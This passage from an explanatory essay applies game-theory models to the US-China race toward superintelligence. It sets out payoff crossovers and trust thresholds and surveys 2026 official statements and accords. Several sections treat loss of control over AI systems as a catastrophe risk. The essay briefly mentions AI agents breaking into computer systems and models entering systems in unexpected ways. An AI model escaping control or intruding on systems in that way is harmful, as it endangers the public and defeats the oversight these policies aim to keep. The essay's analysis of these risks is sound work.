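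Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He dismisses a treaty before that point as "fanciful", because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. His plan requires a lead so large that China knows it has lost, and he has in mind about two years, but estimates of the American lead in late 2026 range from four months to a year.

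The rival might also attack before the winner is ready to make an offer. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives for a first strike while the outcome is still open. Rendall and colleagues add that states might strike early in a crisis because they fear losing their deterrent, even if that fear is unjustified. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* argues that the race would be disastrous for Americans even if their superintelligence were sure to be docile and in good hands, because an American victory could provoke a war. The arguments that the winner will gain a decisive advantage therefore also count against pursuing one, since a rival who is convinced by them has more reason to attack first.

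### Whose values would prevail?

If the winner could dominate, the value of leading would depend on how the winner used its power. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever. Obedient robots would replace the soldiers and police who might rebel, and AI systems could check every citizen for disloyalty. He points to China's mass surveillance, its crushing of Hong Kong's freedom and its detention of a million Uyghurs. He defends democracy because it lets people discover and correct their mistakes, and he does not claim to know the right values himself.

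niplav rated a Chinese victory much more highly, at 0.8 in a race, mainly because extinction is so much worse and because everyday life in China seems tolerable for most people. niplav also doubted that the winner's identity would matter in the long run, and quoted a remark that nobody walking around Europe today would notice if Carthage had beaten Rome. A commenter replied that people probably would notice if Carthage had then built a superhuman AI that shared its values. The reply is a good one. Past victors lost control of their successors, whereas a regime that never has to fear rebellion might keep its laws for as long as it liked.

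The same technology would give enormous power to whoever controlled it in the United States. Mateusz warns that the government and the companies that built the system could become a small ruling class in effective control of civilisation, which would erode the democracy the race was meant to protect. niplav gave a 35% chance that the Americans in charge would ignore the public and seize power.

In the first worked case, suppose that such a takeover would make an American success worth only 0.5, the same as the rival's. With a 35% chance of a takeover, an American success is worth 0.825 on average. If not racing carries a 10% risk, racing then breaks even at a risk of about 33%, down from 40%. On these assumptions, there is still a case for racing despite a large risk of takeover at home, but it would weaken further if the secrecy and urgency of a race made a takeover more likely.

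### Who would be more careful?

A country might also want to be first because it trusts itself to build a safer system. This belongs in the formula as a difference in *q*, and counting it in *L* as well would count the benefit twice. In niplav's model, an American victory in a race is worth 0.215 more than a Chinese one, and 0.08 of that comes from the lower risk of catastrophe. Safety-minded AI companies make a similar argument about their competitors.

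niplav thought a Chinese system would be riskier because the alignment problem had received less attention in China. But niplav also suggested that the Chinese government might act more coherently than the American one if its leader came to see AI as a threat to human survival. Since both countries would cut corners in a race, the American advantage in safety may shrink just when it matters most.

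Aschenbrenner's answer is to have a lead long enough to use some of it for safety. The United States might, for example, delay for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. He thinks having a two-year lead rather than a two-month one could decide whether this is possible. At Lund's 40% and *k* = 0.2, two months of safety work would cut the risk only to about 38.5%, while two years would cut it to 25.6%. A longer lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it, which will be very hard for a government that believes even a few months' lead could bring total military dominance.

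A country that waits can make its own system safer, but if it falls behind, a rival may launch a dangerous one first. Making the rival's system safer can then reduce *q* more than further safety work at home. A country that expects to lose the race therefore has a selfish reason to share safety research with the likely winner, unless the research also makes the winner's system more powerful.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that scenario unrealistic. They think racing gives the rival a reason to race too, and that holding back makes a race substantially less likely.

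## How two rivals' choices depend on the risk they see

One side's restraint can make a race less likely only if its rival's choice depends on what it expects that side to do. People who favour racing often describe the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing in this form before rejecting it. The main alternative is a *stag hunt*, or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Which game two governments are playing depends largely on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

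### The crossover between the two games

Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 0 to each side, winning with a system that stays under control is worth *W*, and catastrophe costs *D*. Losing to a rival whose system stays under control is as bad as winning is good. Whoever builds first loses control with probability *q*, and if both build, each is equally likely to be first. One side's expected payoffs are then:

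| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* |
| Build | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −*qD* |

If the rival builds, it is better to build too, because the risk of catastrophe is the same either way and an even chance of winning is better than certain defeat. If the rival holds back, building pays only when (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, which means

*q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*)

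The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below this crossover and a stag hunt when it is above. The crossover is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

This crossover is the same as the risk threshold for a government without a rival, because a government whose rival holds back faces the same choice. On the scale where today's world is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, *D* is 1 and *W* is *V* − 1, so the crossover equals 1 − 1/*V*. How bad it would be to lose does not affect the crossover, because a side that builds alone can't lose.

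*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, uses this formula to answer Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement. Ash wrote on social media in 2026 that "the deterrence math doesn't work" unless p(doom) is "well north of 50%". He argued that a country that keeps nuclear weapons can fire back if attacked, but a country that has given up superintelligence cannot suddenly build one when its rival switches one on.

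Ash's 50% threshold is right only for a government that thinks extinction is no worse than winning is good. If extinction is nine times as bad, any risk above 10% makes mutual restraint stable. But he is right about retaliation. Even at a 40% risk, a government that is sure its rival will build should build too. Above the crossover, a government holds back for fear of its own system, but only while it trusts its rival to hold back too.

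At low enough risk, there may be no dilemma either. A commenter on the post thought that even the losing side might do fairly well, and the author agreed that both sides could then prefer racing over mutual restraint. For example, if *V* = 2 and the loser gets 1.5, even defeat is better than today's world, and both sides prefer racing at any risk below 43%. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma only between 43% and 50%, and a stag hunt above 50%.

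### How much trust restraint needs

A government above the crossover still has to judge whether its rival will hold back. In the simple game, restraint is the better choice if the probability that the rival holds back is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence is:

| Risk of catastrophe | Losing as bad as winning is good | Losing three times as bad |
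|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 40% | 17% | 29% |

A government that sees a 12% risk therefore needs to be nearly certain that its rival will hold back too, while one that sees a 40% risk can hold back despite serious doubts about its rival. As the last column shows, the fear of losing can make a government need more confidence in its rival than it has, but it can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

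Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same reasoning to argue that governments could rely on imperfect ways of checking each other. The wider the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race, the less certain each side has to be. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0, so a government needs only 11% confidence in its rival. (Their printed table seems to have the two one-sided payoffs the wrong way round. Read in the usual order, it would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.)

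A country that breaks an agreement might also lose the race it starts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers countries that value winning at most 1.5 times as much as an agreement and face at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. Such a country would need odds of about three to one on winning before breaking the agreement seemed rational. If the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, the required chance of winning is 1/(0.9 × 1.5), or about 74%. If winning were worth twice as much as the agreement, with the same risk of catastrophe, odds of about five to four would be enough.

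All of this assumes that the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do. A race could well be more dangerous, because a lone builder has no competitor to hurry it. Suppose the risk is 20% in a race but 5% for a side that builds alone, and catastrophe is again nine times as bad as winning is good. Building alone is then worth 0.5*W*, so mutual restraint is unstable even though the risk in a race is far above the 10% crossover. But each side loses 1.8*W* in a race and only 1.4*W* if it lets the rival build alone. Each side would therefore rather give way than race, but hopes the other will give way first. Game theorists call this *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

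### Cutting corners on safety

Developers can also choose how carefully to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, studies this choice with an early formal model of an AI race. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each team has a capability, which determines how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A higher level slows the team down, but the level is also the probability that the team's system causes no disaster if the team wins.

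*Enmity*, *e*, measures how much each team minds losing to a rival. At 0, a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers that success as bad as a disaster. In the terms used so far, enmity is leadership value as a share of the value of success.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. This is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so the leader can prevent it only by keeping its safety at or below Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.1 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is only 0.1. If enmity falls to 0.2, its safety can rise to 0.5.

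If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model gives these average risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

These levels are too high to take literally, because the model makes disaster certain for a team that takes no precautions, but the differences between them are more informative. Adding teams increases the danger because the best two are likely to be closer together, with the average gap falling from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five. Knowledge also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind can cut safety a little and be certain of overtaking. Without that knowledge, the same cut would only slightly improve its chance of winning.

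With two fully hostile teams, disclosure lowers the risk below 50% if the gap turns out to be more than half the range, because the leader is then under less pressure. This happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise disclosure raises the risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, 2024) studies how safety investment changes when countries are unsure of each other's capabilities. Governments that want a stable pause need to show each other that they have stopped, but on this model they may have reason to withhold information about their capabilities.

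### A shared cost that cancels out

In a RAND Corporation study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would choose to accelerate. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. If they make the same choice, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*.

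Suppose *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2. If the rival is careful, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. That is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, and it is not worth doing if *c* is higher. Restraint is therefore stable if

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

But if the rival accelerates, the country suffers the loss *c* whatever it does. Accelerating raises its chance of being first from 20% to 50%, which is again worth 2.4, so it should accelerate even if *c* is 1,000. A large *c* makes mutual restraint possible in this model, but a mutual race remains just as stable.

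The second result depends on the doubtful assumption that the world suffers the harm *c* even if the careful country wins. If only a hasty winner causes harm, then with the same numbers mutual restraint is stable once *c* is above 3. Once *c* is above 12, a country should stay careful even if its rival accelerates, because it still has a 20% chance of winning and so preventing the disaster.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race that has already begun, in which each side is deciding when to deploy. Its central premise is that a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the comparison between going first and going second. Tan calls the conditions under which both sides deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region, because deployment carries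 an expected loss in more cases while the reason to go first stays the same. Tan therefore expects smaller disasters not to slow the race, and proposes making developers liable for the harm or sharing the winner's prize.

In both Tan's model and RAND's coordination game, which Tan presents as a contrast, the prospect of shared harm cannot deter a country whose rival is certain to go ahead. The models differ on whether both countries could still stop. Tan's conclusion is too strong if one country can build AI more safely than the other, because the danger then depends on who wins and no longer cancels out when a country compares its options.

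### Choosing again and again

Governments revise their plans as technology advances, and a country that accelerates this year can expect its rival to respond next year. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a repeated version, in which AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. One strategy, called a *grim trigger*, is to stay careful until the rival accelerates and then to accelerate forever.

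With the same *A*, *B* and *x*, let *c* be 1, which would make a single choice a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and both speeds bring the same income until then. A country that breaks the truce gets a one-round head start, worth 10% of 2.4, or 0.24. It also starts a permanent race, which lowers its payoff by 1, so it should keep the truce. If the rival took five rounds to notice, AGI would have a 41% chance of arriving within those rounds and the head start would be worth 0.98, almost enough to justify breaking the truce.

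The truce also weakens as AGI gets closer. If the chance of AGI arriving were 50% a round, even a single round's head start would be worth 1.2. RAND's model keeps this chance constant, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. A country also has more reason to choose whichever approach, fast or careful development, is more profitable long before AGI arrives.

Repetition does not always help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, models the United States and China as starting in a prisoner's dilemma where the stable outcome is mutual sabotage. Repeated play worsens their rivalry, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

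In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, instead of choosing between two fixed courses. Safety research improves at a steady rate, *g*, measured as a share of full speed. While the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. The firms can avoid it by *pacing*, which means advancing only as fast as safety does.

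Whether racing or permanent pacing is stable depends on how dangerous it is to race. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. Between that and (1 − *g*)α, either can be stable. Above (1 − *g*)α, a race in which both firms always go at full speed is no longer stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, two firms that start level would each earn 0.400 by pacing and 0.345 by racing, in units of initial profit. But if a firm is slightly ahead and its rival is determined to race, it earns 0.340 by slowing down and 0.345 by racing, so it should keep racing.

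Above the upper boundary, a leader gains from slowing down even if its rival never does, because a brief period without danger is worth more than the part of its lead it gives up. Racing is therefore not always the best response to a rival that races. The leader can reduce the danger by slowing down because it controls how far the most advanced system gets ahead of safety, whereas a careful country in RAND's model cannot reduce the danger at all.

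Faster safety research favours pacing in this model. Secret progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival sees it. With the same α, β and *g*, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing can be sustained at a disaster rate of 0.6 if each firm sees the other's progress after a delay of no more than 0.09 units of time. The limit rises to 0.61 at a disaster rate of 0.9, and at a rate of 1 or more pacing can be sustained with any delay. So the more dangerous racing is, the longer the firms can go without seeing each other's progress. The firms in the model maximise profit and care about a disaster only because it would end that profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

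### A leader and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues give one of two rival states a lead, Δ, and ask when each would pause. They assume that racing makes a state faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *L*, and a catastrophe −*C*. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck affects the result. If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

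Each state has two thresholds. If *p* is its rival's chance of winning when both choose the same course, it should pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*L*/*q*)(1 − e^(−*q*/σ))*p* − 1

and pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ ((1 − *q*)*L*/*q*)(e^(*q*/σ) − 1)*p* − 1

When the states are level, *p* is one half for both. With *L* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *q* = 15%, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both race or both pause, depending on trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony.

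| Leadership value, *L* | Uncertainty, σ | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. So does more uncertainty, because extra speed is then less likely to decide who wins.

A lead can make the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. With Δ = 0.2 and the first row's values, the leader wins 88% of the time if both make the same choice. Its threshold for pausing against a racing rival falls to about 1.35, while the laggard's threshold for pausing alongside the leader rises to about 3.6. If *C* is 3, the leader pauses because, against a racing laggard, pausing is worth 0.45 to it and racing only 0.30. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% and its expected value from 0.12 to 0.15. Roussel and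 colleagues call this outcome Subversion. The overall risk of catastrophe is about 6%, which is lower than in a mutual race but caused entirely by the laggard. If *C* were above 3.6, the laggard would pause too.

An experiment with human players supports the prediction about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices, so attitude to risk alone did not explain their decisions. A laboratory game can't show how large the effect would be for a government, but it makes it more believable that falling behind would push a government towards unsafe development.

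The prediction about the leader is weaker. A state that pauses in this model can still win, with a 62% chance in the example, so "pause" means taking every precaution while continuing to compete. A leader that truly halted while the laggard raced would eventually lose. With *C* = 3, halting is worth −0.45 to the leader and racing is worth 0.30, so it should race. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a middle option, in which a state puts more effort into safety while it continues, but this is close to what their leader already does when it pauses.

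The model also uses one number for both the risk of racing and the speed it brings, so raising the risk from 15% to 40% also makes racing faster. For two evenly matched states, mutual restraint then becomes easier to sustain (its threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.2), but it takes a far worse catastrophe to make either state hold back alone (that threshold rises from 8.9 to about 39). Someone who believes that racing is dangerous but brings little extra speed should expect a much weaker temptation to race.

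### Is the race self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should prefer mutual restraint. Those reasons assume that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. The same assumptions also make a race more likely to end in an attack by a rival, a loss of control or a seizure of power at home. They think a country could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win. But rivals who did not understand the stakes would not be racing, a project this large is unlikely to stay secret, and rivals who thought they could win would leave the leader no time to spare for safety. A system that could defeat any army would also be especially dangerous if its developers lost control of it.

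They also offer an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks its own superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of loss of control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. It should therefore build, because a 10% risk is lower than a 20% risk. But an agreement that cut China's chance of building to 5% would reverse the choice, even if the United States still considered defeat as bad as extinction.

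Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but think that a non-negligible risk of war, loss of control or domestic upheaval is enough to make both countries prefer restraint. By the crossover formula, that is true only if winning is worth little compared with how bad a catastrophe would be. They meet this condition by assuming that both governments want security rather than conquest, so neither gains much from building if its rival is not building. But a government that wanted to dominate would value a decisive advantage highly. If it valued winning as much as it feared catastrophe, it would break an agreement at any risk below 50%. Their argument therefore works for two defensive governments, provided each believes the other is defensive too.

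### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risk, and Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective fact known to both. Suppose instead that Ward advises one government and Lund advises its rival. Ward still puts the risk at 2% and Lund at 40%. Both think catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, so the crossover is 10% for both.

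Ward's government is in a prisoner's dilemma. Building alone would be worth 0.8*W* to it, so it would build even if it were sure that Lund's government would hold back. Lund's government would prefer to hold back if Ward's did, but it knows that Ward's will build. It expects to lose 3.6*W* in a race and 4.2*W* if it stays out, so it races too, even though Lund thinks the race has a 40% chance of killing everyone.

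Even so, both governments would gain from an enforced agreement. Ward's government expects to lose an average of 0.18*W* in a race, slightly worse than mutual restraint, because the even chances of winning and losing the same amount cancel out, leaving the 2% risk of catastrophe. But their disagreement about the risk rules out an agreement that both would keep voluntarily. Lund's government would need a way to detect and respond to a breach, or would have to convince Ward's that the risk is higher. If both put the risk at 21%, halfway between their estimates, they would be in a stag hunt, and trust would be enough to sustain an agreement.

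Disagreements this large are plausible. About 51% of respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10% or more. If each government took its estimate from a randomly chosen respondent, both estimates would reach a 10% crossover only about a quarter of the time.

Doubt about the other side's estimate alone can start a race. Suppose both governments privately put the risk at 15%, so each needs to be 63% confident that the other will hold back. If each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other's estimate is below 10%, neither can be more than 60% confident, and both race. They agree about the danger but do not know it. Publishing their estimates would help if each believed the other's, but a government with a very low estimate would have a reason to exaggerate it so that the other side held back.

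Agreement is even harder with more countries and companies. Rendall and colleagues warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors decides the outcome for all. They cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Suppose the true risk is well above the crossover, but each actor able to build superintelligence has an independent 10% chance of wrongly estimating that it is below. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 19% with two actors, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Assuming two actors is reasonable while only two countries have enough computing power to build superintelligence, but less so if the technology becomes cheap enough for others to build.

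## What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have published an estimate of extinction risk or of how much it values being first. Outsiders have to infer both from what officials say, which policies they choose and what they fund.

The fact that a government is racing reveals little. A government that expects its rival to build will usually build too, whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. It will also build in a *deadlock*, where it would rather have a race than mutual restraint, perhaps because it expects to do well even if it loses. The difference lies in how it would respond to an offer of restraint:

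| Game | Rival races | Rival promises to hold back and would keep its word | Rival offers an enforced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | race | race | refuse |
| Prisoner's dilemma | race | race | accept |
| Stag hunt | race | hold back | accept |

Officials' statements are weak evidence of what their governments believe, because a government can gain by sounding worried, so that its rival slows down, or confident, so that its rival gives up. Policies are better evidence when a government loses something by adopting them, such as export income or votes.

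### What American officials say

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) also quotes him blaming unnamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". He denied playing down the risks, but expected AI to do more good than harm "by a lot". Taken at face value, these remarks imply a high leadership value and a risk estimate no higher than Ward's 2%.

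On 24 September, hours before he met Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with Xi's more cooperative tone later that day. A president in a prisoner's dilemma would prefer an enforced slowdown to a race, so he would regret that his rival wanted no new limits. Trump presented China's position as a point of agreement, which fits a deadlock better.

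Trump sounded more worried after he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told reporters the next day that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he was also open to "reasonable" regulation, though not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". But at the same press conference he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". His administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the claim covers AI in general, not only systems that far exceed human performance.

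Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave a more specific reason to lead when he told CNBC that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A government that wanted only to defend itself against Chinese systems would lose little from an agreement that reliably stopped both sides, unlike one that wanted to dominate.

### What American policy shows

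Export controls are the clearest evidence that the American government values its lead, because it gives up sales of advanced chips to hold China back. They are much weaker evidence of how dangerous the government thinks AI is. Controls can widen the American lead without making American developers hurry, so an official who puts the risk of extinction at 40% might support them as strongly as one who puts it at 2%.

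The controls also have gaps, because the government allows some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said in November that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, but added that China would then make its own. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. They could disagree about whether controls preserve a lead even if they agreed on how much it is worth.

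Trump also supports building more data centres, although voters of both parties showed in November's midterm elections that they oppose unchecked growth. He has announced penalties for companies that try to build them abroad. He must expect a lot from AI to risk votes for data centres, but he might want faster economic growth as much as victory over China. Military plans are more directly about rivalry with China. On 30 September, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

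Company spending is harder to interpret. Businesses build data centres because they expect to make money, which they could do even if their government did not care about being first. A Chinese company's investment in superintelligence would likewise show what its managers expect to earn, not how much Xi fears an American victory.

The main American safety measure is a voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that officials and companies set on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. It is also to announce how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee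 of each company's board should have met by then to review compliance.

None of these steps limits how fast a company may develop AI. They do suggest that officials take the danger of uncontrolled systems more seriously than Trump's remarks in Ireland implied, since a government that saw no danger would have little reason to ask for auditors. But the accord came five weeks before the elections, so it may have been a response to worried voters.

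### Congress and the voters

Members of Congress disagree about whether to slow AI development. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wants "some guardrails" but does not want to lose the American edge over China. He also rejected an emergency moratorium, according to Mundo Now's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for decisive action to slow development but proposed no concrete steps. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said that neither could wait until 2027.

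Some Republicans have begun to worry about Trump's apparent lack of concern, according to Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*, a Greek article that draws on the Washington Post. If Congress forced a slowdown, the United States could hold back even under a president who would rather race, so China's leaders have to predict how both Congress and Trump will act.

Mundo Now also mentions an NBC News poll in which 70% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Not all of them necessarily fear extinction or want a slowdown, since the voters in both parties whom Associated Press describes as alarmed about farmland, water supplies and electricity bills could give the same answer. Still, American politicians have to face these voters, whereas China's leaders do not face competitive national elections, so polls there would be a poorer guide to policy.

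### What Chinese officials say and do

In September, China's foreign ministry rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei's essay had warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Guo may therefore have been objecting to the treatment of China as an enemy, and his words do not show that he thinks AI is safe.

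Xi's remarks suggest some concern. At the White House on 24 September, he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". He repeated the point in Shenzhen, telling Trump they should work together to prevent AI security risks, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

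Xi might say this even if he saw little danger. Roytburg points out that such language lets China present itself as the responsible power. China, which is behind, would also gain if it persuaded the United States to slow down. But if these were his only aims, Chinese officials would probably have welcomed the American companies' calls for a slowdown. Instead, the foreign ministry attacked them. Officials may have suspected a plan to preserve the American lead, because Amodei wants to keep export controls on China while American companies slow down.

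"Human control" is also a vague phrase. It could mean that AI systems must not escape everyone's control, which is the danger p(doom) refers to, or only that a person must approve military strikes. Xi's words are consistent with a risk estimate of either 1% or 30%.

Some evidence suggests that China values a strong position in AI, but it does not show how much worse an American victory would be for China than a Chinese one. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests before the September summit. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators claim further American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. This could all come from a wish to dominate, or from a fear that others will cut China off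 from the technology.

China's diplomacy suggests that it fears being shut out of AI technology. In July, it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and promised to share AI with the developing world. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Beijing might therefore view a proposal to pause very differently if it came with access to chips.

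### The dialogue since May

Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the first talks, in New York in September, Bessent proposed to the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The summit that week produced a formal dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which are almost identical, though the next exchange is set for "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

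On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government seems to have announced a separate session that month, so the summit may have been the promised exchange.

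The most specific result of the talks was an understanding about weapons. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that AI makes and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The article also notes that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the new understanding would work.

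A rule that a person must approve major attacks would not slow AI development. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". Two governments in a deadlock could both accept it, because neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake.

The incident channel could matter more. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested it might cover AI agents that break into computer systems, or accidental cyberattacks that shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

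Such reports could help two worried governments learn that they agree. In the earlier example, two governments that both saw a 15% risk raced because each thought there was a 40% chance that the other saw much less danger. A shared report of a serious accident might lower that 40% to 30%. Each could then be up to 70% confident that the other would hold back, which is above the 63% it needs. But an accident report does not prove that a country has stopped training new systems.

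### How close the race is

American officials describe a comfortable lead over China. Bessent says the United States is "obviously" ahead, and Trump says it leads "by a lot". Amodei and the AI Futures Project estimate a more modest lead of between four months and a year. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the United States has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

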